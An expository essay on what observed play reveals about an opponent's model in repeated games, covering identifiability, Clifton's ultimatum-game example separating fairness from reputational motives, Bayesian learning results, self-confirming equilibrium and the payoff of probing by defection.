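# Identifying an opponent's model from observed play in repeated games

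## Repeated games, opponent models and the meaning of identifiability

A repeated game is one that the same players play many times, each seeing what the other did in earlier rounds. Two shops that reset their prices every week are playing one. A player who stays in such a game long enough will usually form an opponent model, a hypothesis about the rule the other player follows and what produces that behaviour. How much of the model a player can learn just by watching is a question for game theory, and also for econometrics, where researchers have worked out what data can and cannot show.

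Suppose two players have played fifty rounds of a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and both have cooperated every time. Nobody has told them when the game will end. The organiser is now about to announce that round fifty-one is the last, and one of the players, the observer, wants to know what her opponent will do when it hears this. What she can infer from the first fifty rounds depends on why her opponent cooperated, and several quite different reasons would have led to the same fifty rounds.

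### The game and three ways of playing it

The stage game is the single game that the players repeat. Here it is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Weinstein and Yildiz (2014), *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, and the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*. Each cell lists the observer's payoff first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
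|---|---|---|
| Observer cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Observer defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (6 against 5 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects), yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Any game with that ordering of the four payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, add another common condition, that taking turns at defecting must not give a player more than steady cooperation. These payoffs meet it, since a player gets 10 from two rounds of mutual cooperation and 6 from two rounds of taking turns.

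A history is the list of all actions taken so far. A strategy is a rule that gives an action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. In a two-round game, a strategy has five entries, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of round one. By round fifty-one there are 4⁵⁰ possible histories, about 10³⁰, but the observer has seen her opponent respond to only one history of each length. She has seen the path of play, the actions that actually occurred.

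Three strategies come up often in this section: always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. As the MIT notes point out, the players cooperate in every round if both use the same one of these strategies, or if one uses tit-for-tat and the other grim trigger. The strategies differ only in how they respond to histories that were never reached. Had the observer defected once by accident and then gone back to cooperating, always-cooperate would have kept cooperating, tit-for-tat would have defected once in reply, and grim trigger would never have cooperated again.

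### How much patience cooperation needs

A player who cares only about points may cooperate in this game because of what happens in later rounds, if those rounds count for enough. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's; a payoff two rounds away gets weight δ², and so on. Players may discount later payoffs because they are impatient or because the game might stop. If another round follows with probability 0.9, a perfectly patient player should value next round's points at 0.9 of this round's. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe how experimenters set δ in the laboratory by ending games at random with a probability that the subjects know. They note that discount factors are difficult to observe in the field.

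Suppose that both players use grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. A player who keeps cooperating collects 5 in every round, worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ). A player who defects collects 6 now and then 1 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again; that is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 5 ≥ 6 − 5δ, so δ ≥ (6 − 5)/(6 − 1) = 0.2. The numerator is a defector's immediate gain, and the denominator is the drop from the temptation payoff of 6 to the punishment payoff of 1. At δ = 0.2 exactly, both plans are worth 6.25. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting forever, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

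So a fairly impatient player can sustain cooperation in this game, but only with the right strategies, and the path does not reveal whether the players have them. Two always-cooperators are not in equilibrium, since either could defect and get 6 instead of 5 without being punished. Two tit-for-tat players have nothing to gain by defecting first if δ is at least 0.2. But if one of them did defect, tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, and each player's payoff would then alternate between 6 and 0 forever. A player with δ above 0.2 would rather let the defection pass, so tit-for-tat rests on a threat that such a player would not want to carry out. An observer who saw only fifty rounds of cooperation could not detect this.

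All of this assumes that the players don't know in advance which round is last. If both know, and each knows that the other cares only about points, the argument for cooperating fails. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Play in the round before then has no effect on what comes next, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. Small doubts about the other player's character can sustain cooperation in the early rounds, a result from the theory of reputation. The observer's opponent had no announced last round to reason back from, so fifty rounds of cooperation are what one could expect from a self-interested player with δ of at least 0.2. Such a player would still defect in a round it knew to be the last.

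### Three explanations of the same fifty rounds

The opponent may be committed, meaning that it follows a fixed plan whatever the incentives. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe commitment types that have no payoffs and "simply play a specified repeated game strategy".

The opponent may instead have an intrinsic preference, a taste for an action or outcome that remains even when it expects no future interaction. It might like cooperating, or dislike letting down someone who has treated it well. Suppose, for example, that the opponent gets w extra points of satisfaction each time it cooperates. Cooperating then beats defecting in a single round whenever w is above 1, because 5 + w exceeds 6 and 0 + w exceeds 1.

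Finally, it may be cooperating only to build or protect a reputation, so that others will treat it better later. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, distinguishes two ways game theorists use the word "reputation". In the first, it just describes an equilibrium like the grim-trigger one above, where a player who defects "loses its reputation" and the partner stops cooperating. In the second, more demanding sense, the other players are unsure what type they face, and a strategic player influences their beliefs by imitating a committed type. In both senses, the motive disappears in the last round because there is no later play to influence.

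Experimental economists face the same ambiguity. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, note that a player in a repeated game does not know whether a partner's kind act is intrinsically or instrumentally motivated. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, divide intrinsic motivation into altruism and a backward-looking wish to repay kindness, and designed an experiment to test both against forward-looking self-interest.

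Some researchers don't sharply distinguish commitment from preference. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, considers only two explanations, and remarks in passing that an intrinsic dislike of unfair treatment can be read as a commitment to refuse unfair deals. Mailath and Samuelson say that the distinction "is not clear cut", and show that in simple cases a commitment can be represented as a preference. If a player gets a payoff of 1 whenever it takes its favoured action and 0 otherwise, it will take that action forever. They caution that it isn't enough for the action to be the best one in each single round, since a player with an ordinary taste for cooperating might still defect today if its partner would reward it enough for that tomorrow.

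The merger is also easier for some plans than for others. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that changing a player's stage-game payoffs can make it an unconditional cooperator but cannot by itself commit it to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player would need to enjoy defecting after a defection and cooperating after cooperation, but a payoff that depends only on what happens in the current round cannot vary with the previous one.

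Separating the two also matters in practice because they respond differently to changes in payoffs. Suppose the opponent's taste is worth w = 2, and the organiser raises the last-round reward for defecting on a cooperator from 6 to 9. Cooperation is worth 5 + 2 = 7 to this opponent, which is more than 6 but less than 9, so it now defects, while a committed opponent still cooperates.

### What it means for a model to be identifiable

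Let M be the set of opponent models the observer considers. An environment specifies the payoffs, the horizon, what each player can see, and how the observer plays. In a fixed environment, each model m in M implies a probability distribution P(m) over possible records of play. The models are identifiable if no two of them imply the same distribution. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give roughly this definition as the one statisticians agree on for parametric models, then extend it to other settings.

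Two models with the same distribution are observationally equivalent. The identified set consists of every model in M that is observationally equivalent to the true one. These are the models that would remain possible even with unlimited data. When the set has only one member, the true model is point identified. Lewbel (2018) uses this term in *The identification zoo*, a survey of the more than two dozen senses in which econometricians use the word "identification".

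An identified set can be informative without being a single value. Suppose the observer assumes that her opponent cares only about points and cooperates only because it expects grim trigger in return. She can then infer from the fifty rounds that δ is at least 0.2, but she learns nothing else about the opponent's patience. Fifty thousand more rounds would not narrow the range, so the identified set for δ runs from 0.2 up to 1.

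Identifiability depends on the environment. If the observer always cooperates, then always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all give probability 1 to an unbroken run of cooperation, so she can't tell them apart. If she defects in round one and cooperates from then on, the opponent's moves run C, C, C, … under always-cooperate, C, D, C, … under tit-for-tat and C, D, D, … under grim trigger, so by round three she can tell which of the three it is. Identifiability also depends on M. Lewbel stresses that identification always requires a model, meaning assumptions about how the data came about. If an observer rules out commitments and tastes from the start, reputation will be the only explanation left because of her assumption, not because of what she saw in the fifty rounds.

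A failure of identification differs from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. Basse and Bojinov trace the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished between problems caused by the variability of finite samples and limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations". As an example of a shortage, suppose that the opponent cooperates at random, with probability either 0.95 or 0.99 in each round. Fifty cooperations in a row have probability 0.077 if the rate is 0.95 and 0.605 if it is 0.99, so the record favours 0.99 by about eight to one. This evidence is only suggestive, but a few hundred more rounds would very probably settle which rate is correct.

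Commitment and reputation both give the fifty rounds probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the data are her odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 1. The ratio is still 1 after five thousand rounds, so if she began by thinking reputation twice as likely as commitment, she will think so for as long as this game goes on. Clifton calls an opponent model unidentifiable when no amount of data from the environment in question would reveal exactly what policy the other agent follows. He also notes that real data are always finite, so models that make only slightly different predictions can be nearly as troublesome in practice.

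### Predicting without knowing the model

An observer who only wants a forecast does not need to identify her opponent's model. Basse and Bojinov define identifiability for any function of the unknown model as well as for the model itself. A function is identifiable from the observations if it takes the same value for every candidate model consistent with them. A prediction is a function of the model, so the observer can be certain what her opponent will do, without knowing why, if every model in the identified set gives the same prediction.

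The table shows what five models imply about the opponent's next move (C for cooperate, D for defect). All five are observationally equivalent over the fifty rounds. The opponent with a taste for cooperating has w = 2 and judges each round on its own. The reputation-builder uses grim trigger while the game is open-ended.

| Opponent model | Game goes on as before | Observer has just defected for the first time | Last round, announced | Last round, temptation raised to 9 |
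|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to always-cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Committed to tit-for-tat | C | D | C | C |
| Committed to grim trigger | C | D | C | C |
| Taste for cooperating | C | C | C | D |
| Building a reputation | C | D | D | D |

The record identifies only the prediction for the unchanged game. The other three columns are counterfactual predictions in a broad sense, about histories or rules that the record doesn't contain, and each divides the models differently. An observer who knew the opponent's strategy could predict what it does after a first defection. To predict what it does in the announced last round, the observer would also need to know the reason behind the strategy, because a committed grim-trigger player and a reputation-builder have followed the same strategy up to now and act differently only when no future rounds remain.

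How much she needs to know which model is right depends on her own options. If she cares only about points and has to play the last round, she should defect whatever she believes about her opponent, so failing to identify the model doesn't affect her choice. Suppose instead that she can sit the round out for a sure 3 points. Playing and defecting brings her 6 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if it defects, so she should play only if she puts the chance of cooperation at 0.4 or higher. That chance is the combined weight she gives to the commitment and preference models, and the fifty rounds have not changed it relative to the weight she gives to the reputation model. Clifton's example, a bargaining game against someone who keeps refusing low offers, has the same structure, except that a wrong guess about the reason for the refusals can leave both players with nothing.

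## A worked example: two explanations for refusing a low offer

In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a sum of money. If the Responder accepts, each takes the share proposed. If it refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder who cares only about money and will never meet the Proposer again should accept any positive offer, so a Proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount allowed. But Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, reports that in anonymous one-off games in the United States and several other countries, the most common offers are 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and Responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time. Raising the stake from $10 to $100 does not make them refuse low offers less often.

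Self-interest can explain the generous offers, since a Proposer who fears a refusal has a reason to offer more, but it explains the refusals less easily. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* points out that refusing makes strategic sense only if the Responder may meet the same Proposer again. Bicchieri adds the case where future Proposers might hear of the refusal. Clifton asks what a Proposer should do when she has watched a Responder refuse low offers many times and can't tell whether it dislikes unfairness or hopes for better offers later.

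### The same threshold for two reasons

Let the pot be 1 and let s be the share offered to the Responder. In Clifton's model, the Responder regards any offer below 0.4 as unfair. F measures how much it dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and I is the future benefit it expects from refusing one, both in the same units as the pot. For an offer below 0.4,

- accepting is worth s − F;
- refusing is worth I.

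The Responder therefore accepts when s − F > I, that is, when s > F + I. If the offer is 0.4 or more, neither F nor I applies, so the Responder always accepts.

Clifton compares two models, in each of which F and I sum to 0.2. In the fairness model, F = 0.15 and I = 0.05. In the reputational model, F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. If the offer is 0.10, accepting is worth −0.05 and refusing is worth 0.05 under the fairness model. Under the reputational model, accepting is worth 0.05 and refusing is worth 0.15. Refusing is therefore better by 0.10 under both models. If the offer is 0.25, accepting is better by 0.05 under both.

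Each model predicts every decision with certainty. Under both models, a record of play therefore has a likelihood of 1 if all the decisions fit a threshold of 0.2, and 0 otherwise. So the Proposer's odds stay where they started, as the observer's did after fifty rounds of cooperation.

She does learn about the sum F + I from the record. If earlier Proposers offered only 0.1 and 0.3, and the Responder refused the lower offer and accepted the higher one, then F + I lies between the two. Offers closer to 0.2 would narrow the range until she knew the sum almost exactly. But no offer in this environment reveals how the sum divides between F and I. If neither quantity can be negative, the identified set consists of every pair with F + I = 0.2, and F could be anything from 0 to 0.2.

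### An offer in a game played once

Now the Proposer has to make her own offer in a game that will be played only once. Both players know this, and each knows that the other knows it. The Responder gains no future benefit by refusing, so the term I drops out and the Responder accepts an unfair offer whenever s > F. The threshold falls to 0.15 under the fairness model and to 0.05 under the reputational model.

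She should consider only two offers, one just above each threshold, because anything higher gives money away without making the Responder more likely to accept. (The payoffs below ignore the tiny amount by which an offer must exceed the threshold.) Let p be the probability she gives to the reputational model. An offer just above 0.15 succeeds under both models and leaves her 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves her 0.95 if the reputational model is true and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.95p. The lower offer is better when

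0.95p > 0.85, or p > 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895.

The threshold is high because she could gain only 0.10 by making the lower offer but could lose 0.85, so she needs odds of at least 8.5 to 1 that the Responder will accept it. Clifton works through two priors. With p = 0.5, the lower offer is worth 0.475, so she makes the higher one. With p = 0.9, the lower offer is worth 0.855, which beats 0.85 by half a per cent of the pot, so she makes the lower one. If the fairness model is true, she then gets 0 instead of about 0.85, because the Responder refuses.

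Clifton acknowledges that he made a bad outcome more likely by putting so much prior weight on the wrong model. The prior is only just high enough to produce the failure, and a Proposer who was even slightly risk-averse would make the higher offer anyway. But the Proposer who makes the low offer has updated her beliefs and calculated her expected payoff correctly. If nine in ten such Responders were reputation-builders, the low offer would earn slightly more on average. She goes wrong because she started with a wrong prior that the record could not correct.

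### An offer that is safe under every remaining model

Clifton's set-up contains an offer that works whichever model is true. He does not look for it, so the calculation is added here. Since F + I = 0.2 and I is not negative, F is at most 0.2. The Responder will therefore accept an offer just above 0.2 in the one-off game, whatever mix of motives lay behind its earlier refusals, and the Proposer will keep about 0.80.

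The table compares this offer with the other two. Regret is how much more the Proposer could have got had she known F. The last column gives her largest possible regret if F can be anything from 0 to 0.2.

| Offer just above | Payoff, fairness model | Payoff, reputational model | Regret, fairness model | Regret, reputational model | Largest regret, F from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.95 |
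| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If Clifton's two models were the only possibilities, an offer just above 0.15 would have the smallest worst-case regret, 0.10. But the record is also consistent with an F of 0.16, and a Responder with that F would refuse the offer, so the Proposer would lose about 0.84. Any offer below 0.2 could be refused in this way, with a regret of more than 0.80. An offer just above 0.2 therefore minimises the largest regret over the identified set. A higher offer than that would only increase her largest regret, because her regret if F is 0 equals the whole offer.

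The guarantee depends on I not being negative. It could be negative if the Responder expects refusals to hurt it later, perhaps because others would stop dealing with it. If I = −0.1, the same record implies F = 0.3, and the Responder would refuse 0.2 once no future interactions remained. A Proposer who can't rule this out can still offer 0.4, which the Responder doesn't regard as unfair, and keep 0.6.

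### What F stands for

Relaxing the example's other simplifications does not always help the Proposer. Clifton's Responder never makes mistakes. If it sometimes erred, and more often when accepting and refusing were close in value, its errors would still depend on F and I only through their sum, because the difference in value is s − (F + I). The errors would make F + I harder to estimate, and the Proposer still couldn't infer F.

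The bigger simplification is that F is one fixed number for every offer below 0.4. Researchers who study the ultimatum game disagree about what an aversion to unfairness is, and Clifton cites two of their papers as examples of the many explanations proposed. One of them, *An embarrassment of riches* (Bicchieri and Zhang, 2012), compares three utility functions meant to explain fair behaviour and stresses that context brings out different motives. People keep more for themselves when an experimenter presents the game as a market exchange than as a problem of fair division.

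Bicchieri's earlier essay shows how such theories can agree about the standard game. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, people dislike unequal outcomes. With a pot of 1, accepting a share x below one half is worth x − α(1 − 2x), where α measures how much the Responder minds getting less than the Proposer. The Responder accepts if x > α/(1 + 2α). In Bicchieri's own theory, people care about a social norm that prescribes a share N, provided they expect others to follow it and to expect the same of them. Accepting less than N is worth x − k(N − x), where k is the Responder's sensitivity to the norm, so the Responder accepts if x > kN/(1 + k). A threshold of 0.2 fits α = 1/3, but it also fits k = 2/3 with N = 0.5, and k = 1 with N = 0.4. So even a Proposer who knew that reputation played no part would not know which of these Responders she faced.

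The two theories make different predictions when a random device chooses the split. Someone who objects only to unequal outcomes would not care who or what chose it, whereas a norm about how people should share need not apply to a machine. Bicchieri reports that Responders accept lower offers if they believe a random device chose the split. A third theory, Rabin's, would also explain this result, because it makes the Responder's utility depend on whether they think the Proposer meant to be kind. Bicchieri objects that Rabin's theory doesn't limit what players may believe, so it allows too many equilibria to predict which one they will play. Halevy and Peters, in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, find that several theories fit the existing results with suitable parameters, and set out to distinguish them by making small changes to the ultimatum game.

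These disagreements matter for the supposedly safe offer, because F may differ between the games the Proposer watched and the one she plays. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes experiments in which Responders refused an 8/2 split much more often when the Proposer could have chosen 5/5 than when the only alternative was 10/0. If all the earlier Proposers had to choose between an unfair split and a worse one, but the new Proposer can offer whatever she likes, the Responder might refuse 0.2 from the new Proposer after accepting slightly more than that from the earlier ones.

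The other paper Clifton cites, Hagen and Hammerstein's *Game theory and human evolution* (2006), raises a doubt about I. It criticises the view that people cooperate and punish in anonymous one-off games because cultural group selection spread norms of regard for others. It concludes that the experimental results expose limits in the models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists usually assume. One such assumption might be that people adjust fully when an experimenter tells them there will be no future rounds. *Maladaptive reciprocal altruism* notes that cooperation in one-off games is consistent with a real willingness to reward and punish strangers, but also with mistakenly using strategies suited to repeated dealings. If Clifton's Responder made that mistake, I would not drop out in the final game. The Responder's threshold would still be 0.2, so the lowest offer it accepted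 would be the one just above 0.2.

### An observation that would separate the motives

To separate F from I, the Proposer needs to see the Responder's choice when refusing cannot bring a later benefit. One offer of 0.10 in such a game would distinguish Clifton's two models. Accepting is worth −0.05 under the fairness model and 0.05 under the reputational model, while refusing is worth 0 under both. To find the value of F, the Proposer would need to see responses to a range of offers between 0 and 0.2.

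Even partly reducing the chance of further play would help distinguish the models. Suppose the chance falls by half, and I falls by half with it. The threshold becomes 0.175 under the fairness model and 0.125 under the reputational model, so the responder would refuse an offer of 0.15 under the first and accept it under the second.

But the Responder has to believe in the change. If it suspects that a future Proposer is watching the test, it has the same reason as before to refuse 0.10. The same problem arises for experimenters. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) argued in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* that an earlier study of refusals had not guaranteed anonymity well enough to rule out concern for reputation.

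### Why strategic settings make the problem worse

Researchers who try to infer a single person's values from behaviour face a similar problem, because different combinations of preferences and beliefs can produce the same choices. Clifton gives several reasons why the problem is worse when that person is also responding to other players.

An opponent may reason about what others will do and about what they expect it to do, and each further level of this reasoning adds another candidate model. With more than two players, each must also consider what the others believe about one another. The reputational model already includes some of this nesting, because a Proposer who believes it must think that the Responder expects its refusals to make other Proposers offer more.

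Opponents may also conceal their motives. In a pooling equilibrium, players with different private information act alike, so nobody can tell them apart. A Responder with a low F has a reason to act like one with a high F, because Proposers who knew the truth would offer it less. Such concealment is a harder problem than having many candidate models, because the Responder can adapt to whatever evidence the Proposer is looking for.

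### Clifton's two remedies

Clifton, who is concerned with AI systems that might bargain with one another, suggests that designers could reduce the danger by giving a system good priors about other agents, or by making sure it can reason over all the models that fit the data.

The Proposer's prior does not have to be very accurate in this example. If the two models are the only possibilities, she offers 0.15 whenever she gives the reputational model a probability below 0.895, and the Responder accepts that offer under either model. But the Proposer can't judge from the Responder's record whether her prior is good enough, so she needs other evidence, possibly from the one-off experiments that Bicchieri describes. If nine in ten people had an F as low as 0.05, it would be surprising for Responders to refuse about half of all offers below 0.2, unless most of those offers were tiny. This evidence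 is useful only if the Responder resembles the people in the experiments and if they behaved as though there were no future.

Reasoning over all the models helps if it makes the Proposer consider possibilities she had left out. Suppose she thinks every F from 0 to 0.2 is equally likely. An offer just above 0.05 has one chance in four of success and an expected value of about 0.24. An offer just above 0.15 is worth about 0.64, and one just above 0.2 is worth 0.80, so she chooses the offer that the regret calculation recommends. But averaging does not protect her from a bad prior. The Proposer with p = 0.9 was already averaging over both of the models she considered, and she still made the offer that failed. Clifton adds that realistic agents may find the averaging too hard to compute. The models here differ only in F, but a Proposer who also had to consider what the Responder believed about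 every other Proposer would have far more models to weigh.

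## Theory: what a record of play reveals about a strategy

Clifton's Proposer could learn almost exactly which offers the Responder would accept in the game she had watched, but not why. The observer who has played fifty rounds of cooperation knows less, because she has never defected and so has no evidence of how her opponent responds to defection. She can get that evidence by defecting, but she may lose more than the evidence is worth.

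### Which histories separate which strategies

Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce identical records against an observer who always cooperates. The table lists, for each pair of strategies, the shortest sequence of observer moves after which the two act differently. It also includes tit-for-two-tats, which defects only if the other player defected in both previous rounds.

| Pair of strategies | Observer's moves | Opponent's next move |
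|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate or tit-for-tat | D | C or D |
| Always-cooperate or grim trigger | D | C or D |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | D, C | C or D |
| Always-cooperate or tit-for-two-tats | D, D | C or D |
| Tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats | D | D or C |
| Grim trigger or tit-for-two-tats | D | D or C |

One or two moves are enough in every case, and they work as well in round fifty-one as at the start. But a record of steady cooperation, however long, contains none of these runs.

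Some strategies differ, but no moves by the observer could tell them apart. Weinstein and Yildiz call two plans equivalent if they lead to the same outcome whatever plan the other player follows. This happens when the plans differ only after histories that the plans themselves rule out. For example, a variant of grim trigger might react only to the other player's defections and not to its own. It differs from the original only in what it does after defecting first, which neither strategy ever does.

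In a two-round game, a strategy has five entries, so there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies. But a player who follows its own plan needs only three entries, one for the opening move and one for each move the other player might make in round one. An opponent could therefore tell apart only 2³ = 8 plans.

Always-cooperate and grim trigger play identically against a partner who never defects, but they are not equivalent in this sense, because a partner who defects gets very different results from them. An observer who cannot tell equivalent plans apart loses nothing, since the difference will never affect her as long as her opponent makes no mistakes. Failing to tell always-cooperate from grim trigger does matter once she considers defecting.

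### What a Bayesian learner comes to know

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies repeated games in which players update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, the players eventually predict future play accurately. It is enough for each player to give the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth.

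An observer can quickly learn to predict an opponent even if she initially gives its true strategy a small probability. Suppose the opponent always cooperates, but the observer gives that a 1% chance and gives a 99% chance to its tossing a fair coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. Every cooperation doubles the odds in favour of always-cooperate. After fourteen rounds, those odds have risen from 1 to 99 to about 165 to 1, and she expects cooperation in the next round with probability 0.997.

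Suppose she had instead divided that 1% equally among always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. She would drop the coin-tossing theory just as fast, and her forecasts of the next move would be just as good. But she would consider the three strategies equally likely for as long as she kept cooperating. Even in round five thousand, she would still put the chance that her opponent would retaliate after a first defection at about two in three.

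Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is therefore about predicting the path of play, and so is the conclusion in their title. They show that if players also maximise their expected payoffs, play comes to resemble the path of some Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. That equilibrium need not consist of the strategies the players are using. Players who predict the path correctly may still be wrong about what would happen at histories that play never reaches, so the proof rewrites each player's strategy at those histories to match what the other player believes.

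Fudenberg and Levine (1993) built a solution concept around such mistakes in *Self-confirming equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct along the path of play but can be wrong anywhere else. Different players can be wrong in different ways. Players never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, because they don't see what others would have done at histories that never arose.

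For example, suppose that both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, but each wrongly believes that the other uses grim trigger. If the discount factor is at least 0.2, cooperating is a best response to that belief, so both keep cooperating and see what they expected. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because neither would be punished for defecting. Each gets one point less per round than they would by defecting while the other cooperates. But if both discovered the truth and acted on it, they would end up with 1 point a round, which is less than they get by cooperating.

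Fudenberg and Levine think that learning could plausibly leave players in such a position. They draw an analogy with bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who gives up on a machine after a few bad results may never find out that it was the better one. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call false beliefs about unreached histories "superstitions" and connect them to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another. They observe that players may never leave a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless they experiment enough with actions off the path.

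Knowing the opponent's payoffs can narrow the possible strategies without any experiment. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine self-confirming equilibrium by having players use this information when they form beliefs about off-path play. An observer who was sure that her opponent wanted only points could discount any threat that would lose it points if carried out. But this relies on an assumption about the opponent's motive, which she doesn't know, instead of evidence about its strategy.

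### Why the right prior is hard to come by

The grain of truth requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. A cautious observer might try to meet it by giving some probability to everything her opponent could do, but *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many games caution conflicts with optimisation.

Part of the difficulty lies in forecasting alone, without any optimisation. Nachbar's 1996 working paper of the same title includes a short proof that no forecasting method succeeds against every strategy. For any rule that turns the history so far into a probability that the opponent will cooperate next, there is an opponent that cooperates whenever that probability is one half or less and defects whenever it is more. This is a valid strategy, and the forecast is off by at least one half in every round. Any prior that lets the observer learn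 must therefore exclude some strategies, and she needs a reason to think that it hasn't excluded the true one.

Even if people prefer simple strategies, a prior that covers simple strategies can rule out the one an opponent actually uses. Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other either tosses a fair coin every round, always shows heads, or always shows tails. Both could learn to predict any of these strategies. The best way to use that ability is to watch the other's first move, then in every later round copy it (the matcher) or show the opposite (the mismatcher). Neither strategy is among the three, so each player has chosen a strategy that the other had ruled out.

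Suppose both players open with heads. From round two onwards, the matcher shows heads, the mismatcher shows tails, and the matcher loses every time. After round two, the matcher has seen both a head and a tail, so the fair coin is the only one of its three theories that still fits. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so the matcher has no reason to change. A fair coin would produce twenty more tails in a row only about once in a million tries, but after seeing them the matcher would still put the chance of heads next round at one half.

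Nachbar argues that adding more complicated strategies to the list doesn't help, because the best response to a richer list is more complicated still. His theorem covers any list that meets a condition he calls neutrality. Roughly, the list must treat both players alike, not depend on the payoffs, and include trivial variants of any strategy already on it. Without such a condition, one could guarantee successful learning by giving both players initial beliefs that already form an equilibrium, but this would assume what the theory was meant to explain.

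Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the play that optimising opponents would produce. In a game where both players earn something only if they choose different actions, an opponent who always chose the same action as the learner would also hurt itself, so the learner can safely ignore that possibility. Norman shows that this makes Bayesian learning possible in many coordination games. The argument doesn't extend to matching pennies, where an opponent gains by exploiting the learner.

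Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the observer's game, the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem assumes that neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, but defection always does better in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Nachbar's proof that no forecasting rule works against every strategy still applies to the observer. A similar conflict between prediction and optimisation can arise in the prisoner's dilemma when a player has a good enough reason to defect as an experiment.

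### What one defection gains or costs

Suppose that 20 rounds remain, that the observer values points in every round equally, and that she thinks her opponent plays always-cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. She can keep cooperating and collect 100 points. Or she can probe by defecting once, cooperating again until she can tell which strategy she faces, and then playing the best response to it.

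Her opponent responds to the defection in round two. If it cooperates, it is an always-cooperator, and she can defect in all 18 remaining rounds. If it defects, she scores 0 because she cooperated, and she has to wait for round three to find out whether it cooperates again. Tit-for-tat does, and she goes back to earning 5 points a round. Grim trigger keeps defecting, so she scores another 0 in round three and then defects for the remaining 17 rounds at 1 point each.

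| Opponent's strategy | Cooperate throughout | Defect once, cooperate ever after | Defect once, then adapt | Gain from probing and adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 100 | 101 | 6 + 5 + 18 × 6 = 119 | +19 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 96 | 6 + 0 + 18 × 5 = 96 | −4 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 6 | 6 + 0 + 0 + 17 × 1 = 23 | −77 |

(These figures ignore the extra point she could take by defecting in the very last round. Including it would change the gains by at most one point.)

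Most of the benefit comes from adapting. The defection itself earns a single point against an always-cooperator, and the other 18 come from exploiting it afterwards. If the observer gives the three strategies probabilities *a*, *t* and *g*, in the order of the table, probing pays when

19*a* > 4*t* + 77*g*.

With equal probabilities she would lose about 21 points on average, so she should not probe. If she could rule out grim trigger, she should probe whenever *a* is above 4/23, or about 0.17. If she could rule out tit-for-tat instead, a defection in round two would identify grim trigger at once, which saves her a point, but she should still probe only if *a* is above 0.8.

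A longer game gives her more time to use what she learns from an experiment, but it also prolongs grim trigger's punishment. With *n* rounds left, she gains *n* − 1 by probing an always-cooperator, but loses 4 against tit-for-tat and 4*n* − 3 against grim trigger. As *n* grows, the loss against tit-for-tat becomes trivial relative to the possible gain, while the loss against grim trigger grows four times as fast as that gain. However long the game, she should not probe unless she thinks always-cooperate is at least four times as likely as grim trigger.

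Grim trigger is awkward to investigate. To distinguish it from tit-for-tat, a player has to defect, return to cooperation, and see her opponent keep defecting. By then the opponent will never cooperate again, so she can do almost nothing with what she has learned in this game.

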